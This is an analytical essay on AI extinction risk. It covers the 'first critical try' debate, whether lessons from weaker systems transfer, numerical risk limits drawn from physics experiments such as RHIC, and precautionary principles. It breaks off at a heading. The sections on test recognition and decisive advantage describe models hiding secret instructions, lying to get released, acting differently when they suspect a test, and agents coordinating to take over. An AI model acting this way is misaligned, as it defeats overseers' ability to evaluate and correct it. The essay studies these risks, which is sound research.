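In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is not asking for provable alignment or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count any survivors as a success. He also thinks that anyone who managed to make extinction less than roughly certain could probably get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort, so practically all the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain extinction.

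In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky also writes that mathematics can't show an AI to be safe, even in principle, and that he and his colleagues at MIRI knew this from the start. A statistical guarantee holds for the conditions in which engineers gathered the data, and a new mission changes those conditions. He denies ever proposing that people should get alignment right from pure theory, without experiments.

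Yudkowsky also disagrees with Yampolskiy that the task is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He expects the methods in it to be simple, like the formula max(x, 0), which made neural networks with many layers much easier to train. Researchers took decades to find and adopt that formula, and in the meantime used a more complicated one that worked badly. With a superintelligence, they would have to rely on the first methods they came up with.

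The claim about the first critical try is therefore about how likely failure is. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Anyone who accepts that figure does not need a special rule about small risks to argue for caution.

Yudkowsky's willingness to accept a risk of almost 50 percent also depended on the alternative. In 2022 he assumed that if nobody used a powerful AI to stop the other developers, one of them would soon kill everyone, so even a risk that high was an improvement. By the time of the 2025 book, he and Soares were calling for an international treaty, and in the supplement they argue that humanity should back away from the problem entirely. If humanity can do that, taking the risk looks far worse than the alternative.

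### When a critical try is dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that having only one attempt is not worrying in itself. Someone who sips from a bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would have no chance to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. The same reasoning applies to extinction. A small experiment near a supervolcano might conceivably set off an eruption that killed everyone, but if the evidence shows that this is extremely unlikely, the lack of a second chance is no reason for alarm.

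People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as in Carlsmith's example of the moon landing. They do this by working first in safer conditions that are similar enough to learn from. Carlsmith thinks the core worry about AI is that nobody can prepare for a superintelligence in this way, and he notes that this claim is separate from the claim that there is only one attempt.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* also argues, more simply, that engineers don't have to build a bridge a hundred times to know it will stand if the blueprints are good enough. But engineers can trust a blueprint because they understand steel and concrete. MIRI complains in *The Problem* that developers grow a neural network through training and can't explain why it makes a particular choice.

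Yudkowsky's third historical example supports Carlsmith's point more than his own. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to prevent a sudden German victory, and in 1940 the Germans went around it through the Ardennes forest. France had no second attempt, but as one commenter observed, Germany didn't have one either, and its plan worked. Yudkowsky also mentions that the French had ignored war games suggesting that an attack through the Ardennes might succeed, so they had some warning from safe exercises.

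Carlsmith then asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four forms of that advantage by how many AI agents (systems that pursue goals by acting on their own) would have to seek power before humans lost everything.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over, without help from any other | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
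| Coordination | A group of agents, able to coordinate, all try together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Very hard, since stopping agents from communicating would not be enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

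Carlsmith thinks that people could plausibly prevent a unilateral advantage, and should try to. The obvious way to restrain one superintelligent agent is to use others. For example, a bank that fears a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent guard. But if only agents B, C and D can restrain agent A, the four together may be able to overpower everyone else. Carlsmith suggests ways to depend less on such agents, such as defensive tools that have no goals of their own and technology whose properties humans can check. Even so, he expects some group of agents to eventually gain a coordination advantage if development continues.

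Agents might also act at the same time without having agreed to. A war or a natural disaster could make a bid for power look promising to many at once, and seeing one agent rebel could prompt others to join.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a plan for superintelligences to police one another gets only one attempt too, because everyone dies if the whole scheme fails. In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky adds that the agents would be clever enough to make a deal among themselves, and that the deal would not protect humans if none of the agents cared about them.

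A scheme that relies on AI agents to check one another does have to work the first time, but its individual parts don't. If one agent tries to seize power and the others stop it, people will have seen a real attempt and survived. This can't happen if a single agent is strong enough to win alone. The protection this gives depends on how different the agents are, because copies of one model would share any flaw produced by its training.

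Some readers of the 2026 post wondered whether the phrase "first critical try" adds anything, since extinction is irreversible whatever causes it. One commenter proposed that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. By this definition, the first attempt to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth usually isn't critical. The asteroid sets a deadline, but with enough warning people could watch one mission fail and send a better one. Launching a superintelligence is different because it might stop anyone from launching another.

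"First" is also a matter of degree. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contrasted the first rocket to reach orbit with a flight to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that had already made the round trip. Only the astronauts are new on the eleventh flight, and nobody expects that to matter. The two sides disagree about where the first dangerous AI would fall between those extremes.

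### How much weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and pioneered training language models from human feedback, answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected people to learn a lot that way. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, added that AI systems might begin to deceive people before they were any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

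Oliver Habryka quoted these replies in the thread under *Irretrievability* and argued that they misrepresented Yudkowsky's point. One of Yudkowsky's defenders explained the complaint with an analogy. Alice asks whether a group of artists will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob accuses her of forgetting that paintings bring in money. Alice knows that they do and was asking whether they would bring in enough. Another commenter reread *AGI Ruin* and sided with the critics, judging Christiano's summary mildly exaggerated and Marks's accurate, because the essay is so gloomy about what can be learned from safe experiments.

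Marks also restated in the thread his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which people could not recover, so there will be critical tries. But he expects that work with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. Such work includes experimenting on those systems, using them to do safety research, and making the rest of society harder to attack. Its value depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He thinks the danger would recur a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happened or people could hand the problem over to AI systems that would deal with it properly.

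One commenter found the same argument in several of the optimists' replies. If a kind of bad behaviour appears early, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do much harm. If it appears late, they can use the earlier, well-behaved systems to work on the problem. But a fix for the early form might not work on the later one, and the well-behaved systems might not be capable enough to help before the dangerous ones arrive.

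Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, is another optimist about transfer. As a commenter summarized him, he thinks that the critical case might not differ from earlier cases in the ways that matter. The same commenter took Yudkowsky's view to be that one difference is probably enough to be fatal. We can express this disagreement with a simple model. Suppose that there are d differences between the last safe test and the critical try, and that each has an independent chance f of causing a fatal failure. The chance of success is then

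(1 − f)ᵈ

If each of ten differences has a 1 percent chance of causing failure, the chance of success is about 90 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the chance of success drops to 11 percent. Suppose work with weaker systems eliminates five of the ten differences. In the optimistic case, the chance of success rises from 90 to 95 percent. In the pessimistic case, it triples from 11 to 33 percent, but failure is still twice as likely as success. So a pessimist can consistently believe that experiments are extremely valuable but won't be enough.

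The numbers are invented, and real differences would not be independent, but the exercise suggests that a useful argument would list the differences and estimate how likely each is to be fatal. *Irretrievability* mostly argues by analogy with wars, startups and spacecraft. Critics in the thread fairly objected that these analogies don't establish how much would carry over for AI, though they don't give a figure either.

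The commenter from the AI Futures Project came closest to doing so. The commenter would expect success about two times in three if people had to get only one critical try right and suffered only from the optimism that affects most large projects. But each generation of AI may help to build the next, so there could be several critical tries. With two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 56 percent. After also accounting for poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy between companies and, above all, the pressure to race, the commenter put the chance of failure on the companies' current plans at roughly 80 to 90 percent. Less than half of that pessimism comes from facing a single critical try, and much of the rest comes from conditions that people could change.

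The same comment describes two ways to make the situation less dangerous. Testing in conditions very close to real use would make the critical try less novel, and monitoring and layers of backup would make a failure less likely to be fatal. Another commenter asked whether research into the internal workings of AI models could also help, by exposing a system that was hiding its aims. Someone agreed, because it would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. A third person replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would catch up.

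### Tests that a model can recognize

An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently. NASA didn't have to worry that Mars Observer would work out whether it was in a vacuum chamber or in space. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

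*The Problem* cites an early sign of this, a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie so that its developers would release it. Apollo Research reported similar findings about an OpenAI model later that year. In November 2026, Anthropic said that one of its new models had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and had done so more often than its other recent models, and that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

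When a model suspects that it is being tested, a good result can be almost worthless. Suppose a model is equally likely to have sound or dangerous aims, and that it always passes a certain test if its aims are sound but passes only when it recognizes the test if they are dangerous. A pass lowers the probability of dangerous aims from 50 percent to 9 percent if the model would recognize the test one time in ten, but only to 47 percent if it would recognize the test nine times in ten. Repeating the test may not help, since whatever revealed the test the first time is likely to reveal it again.

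A model can suspect that it is being tested without having bad aims, just as a conscientious employee may notice a surprise inspection but would have behaved the same way without one. Suspicion makes it harder to tell a model with good aims from one that behaves well only because it suspects a test, so a good result deserves less trust, but the suspicion isn't evidence of a hidden plan.

Both sides can find support in these observations. Marks predicted in 2022 that deceptive behaviour might appear while systems were still bad at it, and the clumsy scheming of 2024 fits that well. Researchers have studied the problem for years in models that could not take over the world. *AGI Ruin*, by contrast, had listed an AI's efforts to appear more aligned than it is among the problems that would not naturally appear at safe levels of ability, but at least some version of that problem appeared early.

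The pessimists can reply that this problem undermines research on the others. If models grow better at recognizing tests, each generation's good results become weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, just as that behaviour matters more. *The Problem* also warns that observers may dismiss a dangerous ability because the first models to show it are so bad at it. Developers who train a model not to voice dangerous thoughts may only teach it to conceal them. The early appearance of deception would then give researchers more time to study it but also make it harder to see.

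No experiment so far has come close to showing how much would carry over to a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues found that a safety argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but that when it is very high the argument may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments, which need support of their own. The belief that good behaviour will survive the move from Before to After is a theoretical argument of this kind, and so is the belief that it won't.

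### Christiano's warning and the evidence that could change minds

Even if experiments can teach us something, Christiano's later statements suggest that this may be little comfort. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one individual against the United States military. He considered it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year alone at about 10 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

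In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He expected better grading of AI systems, and fixes for the ways they exploit flaws in the grading, to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. He wanted companies to pause work on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

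Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from weaker systems but still considers the danger severe. Learning reduces the risk only partly, and the remaining risk may be far too large. Learning also takes time, and under his forecast people may have very little of it.

A good record of predictions should reassure the pessimists somewhat. Before training each new model, developers could write down how it would behave in situations it could not distinguish from real use. If those predictions came true over several large increases in ability, without new repairs each time, that would be evidence that what developers learn from one model carries over to the next. One commenter on the 2026 post said it would count for a lot if safety researchers at the leading companies believed they could learn a great deal from one model to the next. Written predictions would be better evidence than the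 researchers' impressions, since people who build a system have reasons to think well of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could object that all such evidence would still come from Before. It would, but a theory that has held through many changes of conditions is more likely to hold through the next one. Insisting that no result from Before could change the odds at all would mean making the claim that Yudkowsky accuses his critics of inventing.

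The optimists should worry if a strong model behaves dangerously and nobody can find any trace of that behaviour in weaker models, even with hindsight. They should also worry if a remedy that worked on one generation fails on the next, or if companies see clear warnings and carry on, because Marks's estimate depends on people using the time well. Anthropic's statement about its suspicious model is modest evidence against the optimists' view, since it concerns a method of checking that seems to be getting less reliable as models improve.

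A drop in how often models mention that they may be in a test would be harder to interpret. Testers might have made their tests more realistic, or models might still detect the tests but no longer mention them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a way to measure detection that doesn't rely on such mentions.

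## Setting a numerical limit on the risk of extinction

Anyone who accepts that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe can't be zero has to choose a risk limit. Physicists argued about such limits long before anyone applied them to AI, because some of their experiments seemed to carry a remote chance of destroying the Earth.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders of the American atomic bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead with the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower.

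Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, tried to work out where this number came from. In the bomb project's own report on the danger, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues gave physical reasons why a nuclear fire could not spread through the air or the oceans. They conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. In 2000, through an intermediary, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, about the number. Bethe considered the report definitive. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and thought it "far, far too large".

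Even the figure varies between accounts. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the number as three in 100,000, ten times higher.

Kent still takes the story seriously. Compton never corrected Buck's account, even though it portrayed him as having gambled with humanity's future, so he probably did say something like it. If so, he believed that a real risk of about three in a million was barely acceptable for the war effort. The number is worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it might still be defensible as a limit, because people can decide how much risk they would accept without knowing how much they face.

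### A bound that allowed 120 deaths

Kent mainly discussed a more recent scare, the fear in 1999 that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might destroy the Earth. RHIC is a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. Physicists paid most attention to the "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. This could happen only if such matter were stable, could carry a negative charge, and formed in RHIC's collisions. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against these conditions convincing.

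Two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so if RHIC could make killer strangelets, cosmic rays should have been making them for billions of years. Busza and colleagues based their argument on the Moon's survival. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode, and concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

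This is an upper bound, not an estimate. The evidence is compatible with any lower value, including zero, and Kent accepts that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. To test whether the bound is reassuring by itself, he supposes that the true risk is as high as the bound allows and asks whether people would still want to proceed.

The expected number of deaths is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About six billion people were alive at the time, so

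0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

A risk of 2 in 100 million is trivial for any one person. Kent compares it to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. He justifies multiplying it by the whole population by making two standard assumptions, that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one, and that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of the number it would kill on average. Together they imply that running RHIC at this risk would be at least as bad as running it knowing that it would kill exactly 120 people. Kent is confident that no government would have approved that.

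Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". But anyone who rejects the result has to deny one of the assumptions, and so hold either that each death matters less when more people die or that gambling with lives is better than losing the same number for certain. A public body would find either position hard to defend.

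Kent then works backwards from one expected death, which corresponds to an extinction probability of one in six billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. He argues that nobody should call a risk negligible unless it is well below this level. A higher risk might still be acceptable, but someone would have to argue that the benefits were worth the expected deaths.

### The reassurances that physicists withdrew

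The physicists had originally described their bounds as ample. Dar and colleagues wrote that theirs made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if each ten-year run had a 2 in 100 million chance of disaster, 50 million successive runs would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

Busza and colleagues made a larger mistake in the first version of their paper, where they said that Dar's bound was 100 million times lower than safety required. A risk 100 million times higher than Dar's bound would make the end of the world likely within five years. They also wrote that some of their own bounds left "a comfortable margin of error", including one of about 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths.

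In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how this might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's existence therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the chance of catastrophe at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its existence is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

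After Kent criticized the paper, Busza and colleagues removed the reassurances. In the revised version, they gave bounds ten times lower, disclaimed any attempt to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and based the case for safety on the theoretical arguments. Kent considers this an adequate scientific response, but he understood that the US government had already approved the experiments based partly on the original version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

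Kent proposed that society agree on limits in advance, with the help of experts who have no stake in the experiment. Otherwise, scientists who want to proceed can declare that whatever bound they have is small enough.

### Stricter limits, and why they have no natural end

Kent also considers a stricter standard than one expected death. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required nuclear waste sites to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in 100,000, and operators to try to reduce it to below one in a million. The most exposed group is small, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten people. Kent concludes that official policy did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy would require the yearly chance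 of killing everyone to be a billion times smaller, or 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a million billion).

This result depends on using radiation as the comparison. Governments regulate radiation unusually strictly, and starting from a hazard they regulate more leniently would give a higher limit.

So far the calculation has counted only people who are alive now. Kent thinks that future lives matter just as much, and he notes that the Board's guidelines gave future people at least the same protection as present ones. He supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a hundred years. That makes

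10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

which is ten million times the present population. The yearly limit has to fall by the same factor, to 10⁻²².

Kent admits that this step is controversial, because it is unclear who suffers a loss when people are never born. For readers who are unsure, he compares a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must place a high value on the generations that would have followed.

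The figure of 10¹⁷ has no special status either, because Kent left out the settlement of other planets, which could make the future population far larger. If the future could hold 10³⁰ lives, the same method would give a yearly limit of 10⁻³⁵. Counting more possible lives lowers the limit further, so the size of the harm alone never justifies choosing one limit over a smaller one.

We have to weigh the benefits of research to decide when a risk limit is strict enough. Kent concedes that his stricter limits may be too strict because they leave out benefits. Basic physics might some day lead to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and the chance of this, though perhaps tiny, need not be tiny compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

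Counting a technology's benefits can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that a technology has a probability p of causing extinction but lowers the probability of extinction from other causes by r. If L is the value of everything that extinction would destroy, the expected loss is p × L and the expected gain is r × L. The technology is worth having when p is smaller than r, whatever the value of L. A superintelligence that removed a 1 percent risk of extinction from other causes would be worth a risk of just under 1 percent, whether the future held ten billion lives or 10³⁰. The 1 percent is only an example, and the comparison assumes that people have no safer way to remove the same risk. But it shows that a huge future does not by itself require a tiny limit, since the size of the future can increase the expected gain as well as the expected loss.

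Kent also replies to the complaint that such limits are utopian and would halt most human activity. He asks critics for specific examples of activities that would have to stop. For RHIC, he thinks that further theoretical work and a gradual programme of experiments could have lowered the bounds considerably, with some delay.

### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave a limit for the risk of extinction from AI in an interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, he said, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

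Russell makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is very little given how much worse extinction would be. If a meltdown would kill 10,000 people, a yearly probability of one in ten million gives 0.001 expected deaths a year. For extinction to have the same expected number of deaths, with eight billion people alive, its yearly probability would have to be about one in eight trillion. Russell's figure for a meltdown is also open to question, since Engels and colleagues give the American limit for reactor core damage as one in 10,000 per year, which is a thousand times looser. Starting from that limit, Russell's method would put the limit for extinction between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

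Russell has defended almost the same number with a different argument. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year.

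Kent had already discussed this "asteroid test", which some people at Brookhaven and CERN had considered using to justify RHIC. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Since humans might survive the impact, Kent puts the yearly risk of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion, the same range as Russell's. But he doubts that one risk can justify another. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, yet nobody would forgive an industry for killing 10,000 unwilling people a year just because far more people die naturally. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so the natural risk may not be fixed.

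In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) bases a limit on the accident rate of commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight, which might be the release of one model, a year of its use, or the whole development of superintelligence.

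The table shows what each limit would permit with eight billion people alive. It counts only present lives.

| Source of the limit | Maximum probability | Period or event | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | Bomb tests | 24,000 |
| Price, from airline accidents | 1 in 10 million | Unspecified | 800 |
| Russell, upper figure | 1 in 100 million | Each year | 80 a year |
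| Russell, lower figure | 1 in a billion | Each year | 8 a year |
| Kent, from one death among six billion people | 1.6 in 10 billion | One experiment | 1.3 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | Each year | 0.000008 a year |
| Kent, counting future generations | 10⁻²² | Each year | 8 × 10⁻¹³ a year |

Kent's three figures are levels that the risk should be far below. Even without this qualification, the highest limit in the table is 30 million billion times the lowest. The proposals share the premises that the risk need not be zero and that ordinary intuitions about small chances are a poor guide when everyone's life is at stake, but there is no agreement on what the limit should be.

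A limit on extinction risk also has to cover all developers together, with some rule for dividing it among them. If ten companies each ran a system with a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million, every company would meet Russell's upper limit while humanity faced ten times that risk. Russell seems to regard this as a task for governments. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged them to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence.

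### Making developers calculate the risk

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI developers to quantify the risks of their systems. Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. In a debate published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark compared AI with medicines. A drug company has to measure how often its product causes each side effect, and experts with no financial interest then decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms. He wants AI companies to meet similar requirements, which would be stricter for more dangerous systems. For the most powerful systems, a company would have to show that it could keep control.

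His opponent Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a certain standard, not for proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed about the parts but said the government also wants to know the overall result, such as how many hours a plane flies on average before it fails. Ball was willing to accept tests with a stated pass mark if critics could specify technical results that would reassure them.

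Ball and Tegmark disagree less than they seem to, because showing that the risk is below a limit doesn't require proving that nothing can go wrong. Ball's objection is therefore stronger against a demand for complete safety than against a numerical limit. But Tegmark can't simply borrow the method used for drugs. Drug companies get their percentages by giving the drug to volunteers and counting those who fall ill, and the risk of extinction can't be measured that way.

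Tegmark did not name a maximum for the Compton constant in the debate, and companies have also been reluctant to name one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI provider a score of 4 percent for how well it set its risk tolerance. The provider had promised to avoid "severe harm" and to bring risks to an "acceptable" level, but it defined neither term. It had no criteria for the risk that a model's own aims might be dangerous. The evaluation recommended that the provider state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths. It also noted that a company building such systems already has a risk tolerance, whether or not it states one.

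### Estimates far above every limit

Many people in the field have estimated the danger, informally called "p(doom)". Whitworth reports estimates of 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent.

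These numbers do not all describe the same event. Amodei told Axios that things had a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly", which might not mean extinction. Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates, collected in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It, varied greatly with the wording. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future by then.

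Still, these figures are all far above every limit in the table. A 10 percent risk of extinction is about 33,000 times Compton's reported limit and a million times Price's ceiling. It amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

Russell's limits are yearly and most of the estimates are totals, so comparing them takes care. Dividing 10 percent by one in 100 million gives 10 million, and dividing 25 percent by one in a billion gives 250 million. By that reckoning, Russell's own statement that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous is far too low. His statement fits a risk of 0.1 percent, and he may have had yearly risk in mind, since a total of 10 percent spread evenly over a century is roughly 0.1 percent a year. But if most of the danger falls within the next decade, as Hubinger believes, the yearly risk is about 1 percent and the excess is ten times larger.

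Less alarmed forecasters also give estimates above Russell's limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 an average probability of 5 percent as of March 2026, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that 3 percent risk is about 40,000 times Russell's upper limit per year. In the debate with Tegmark, Ball gave a p(doom) of 0.01 percent. Spread over a century, even that estimate is one in a million per year, or 100 times Russell's upper limit.

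Ball later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. Bethe had a similar opinion of Compton's number. An obvious objection to the comparison is that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), as Grey and Segerie point out. Each estimate combines one person's views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to align, how well governments will respond and how things might go wrong. Axios observes that inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Russell himself testified that he didn't know where the widely quoted figures came from, beyond people's best guesses.

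Price replies that people routinely use rough judgements to manage risk. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch, but they had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so in his view the two cases differ only in degree. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is itself a choice, they must use whatever probabilities they can get from experts. Because wrongly dismissing a warning could do great harm, the burden of proof also falls on those who dismiss it. Price accepts that someone could abuse this reasoning to block almost anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome (a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging), but he notes that the probabilities experts give for AI are not tiny.

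The space shuttle is a good example of how rough expert estimates of risk can be useful. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle lost two crews in 135 missions, so the engineers' estimate was much more accurate than the managers' target. But those engineers knew their machine well and had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, and even if this is only a difference of degree, it can be a very large one.

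Price's reply also works better for rejecting a system than for approving one. Even if Hinton's estimate is a thousand times too high, the corrected figure would still exceed every limit in the table. People may be able to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000 by rough judgement, as they did at NASA, but they can't tell 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million that way. Expert opinion could therefore be enough to show that a developer fails Russell's test, but the developer would need some other kind of evidence to pass it.

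## Precautionary principles and the avoidance of ruin

Precautionary principles are a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely. They offer guidance when a risk limit is of little use because no one can tell whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of their appeal to past mistakes such as the handling of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

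### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is the action they should take. The remedy may be anything from funding research to banning the activity.

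Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This removes one excuse for inaction but requires very little else. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could take no precautions and still comply, so long as it didn't give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

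About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it requires whoever proposes an activity to prove it safe. Turner and Hartzell complain that this leaves open how much precaution is too much. It also leaves open what kind to take. People can abstain from an activity, make an accident less likely, limit the damage, or prepare to repair it afterwards. Irreversibility rules out repair after an existential catastrophe, but it gives no reason to prefer abstaining to making the accident less likely.

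Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes separate principles for two kinds of harm that are often grouped together under the word "precaution". For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, he recommends spending resources to keep options open, as he does in his 2008 paper. For harms that could be catastrophic, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. A failed superintelligence could be both irreversible and catastrophic. Irreversibility is a reason to gain time, while the size of the loss justifies giving bad outcomes more attention than usual.

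### Choosing the option with the best worst case

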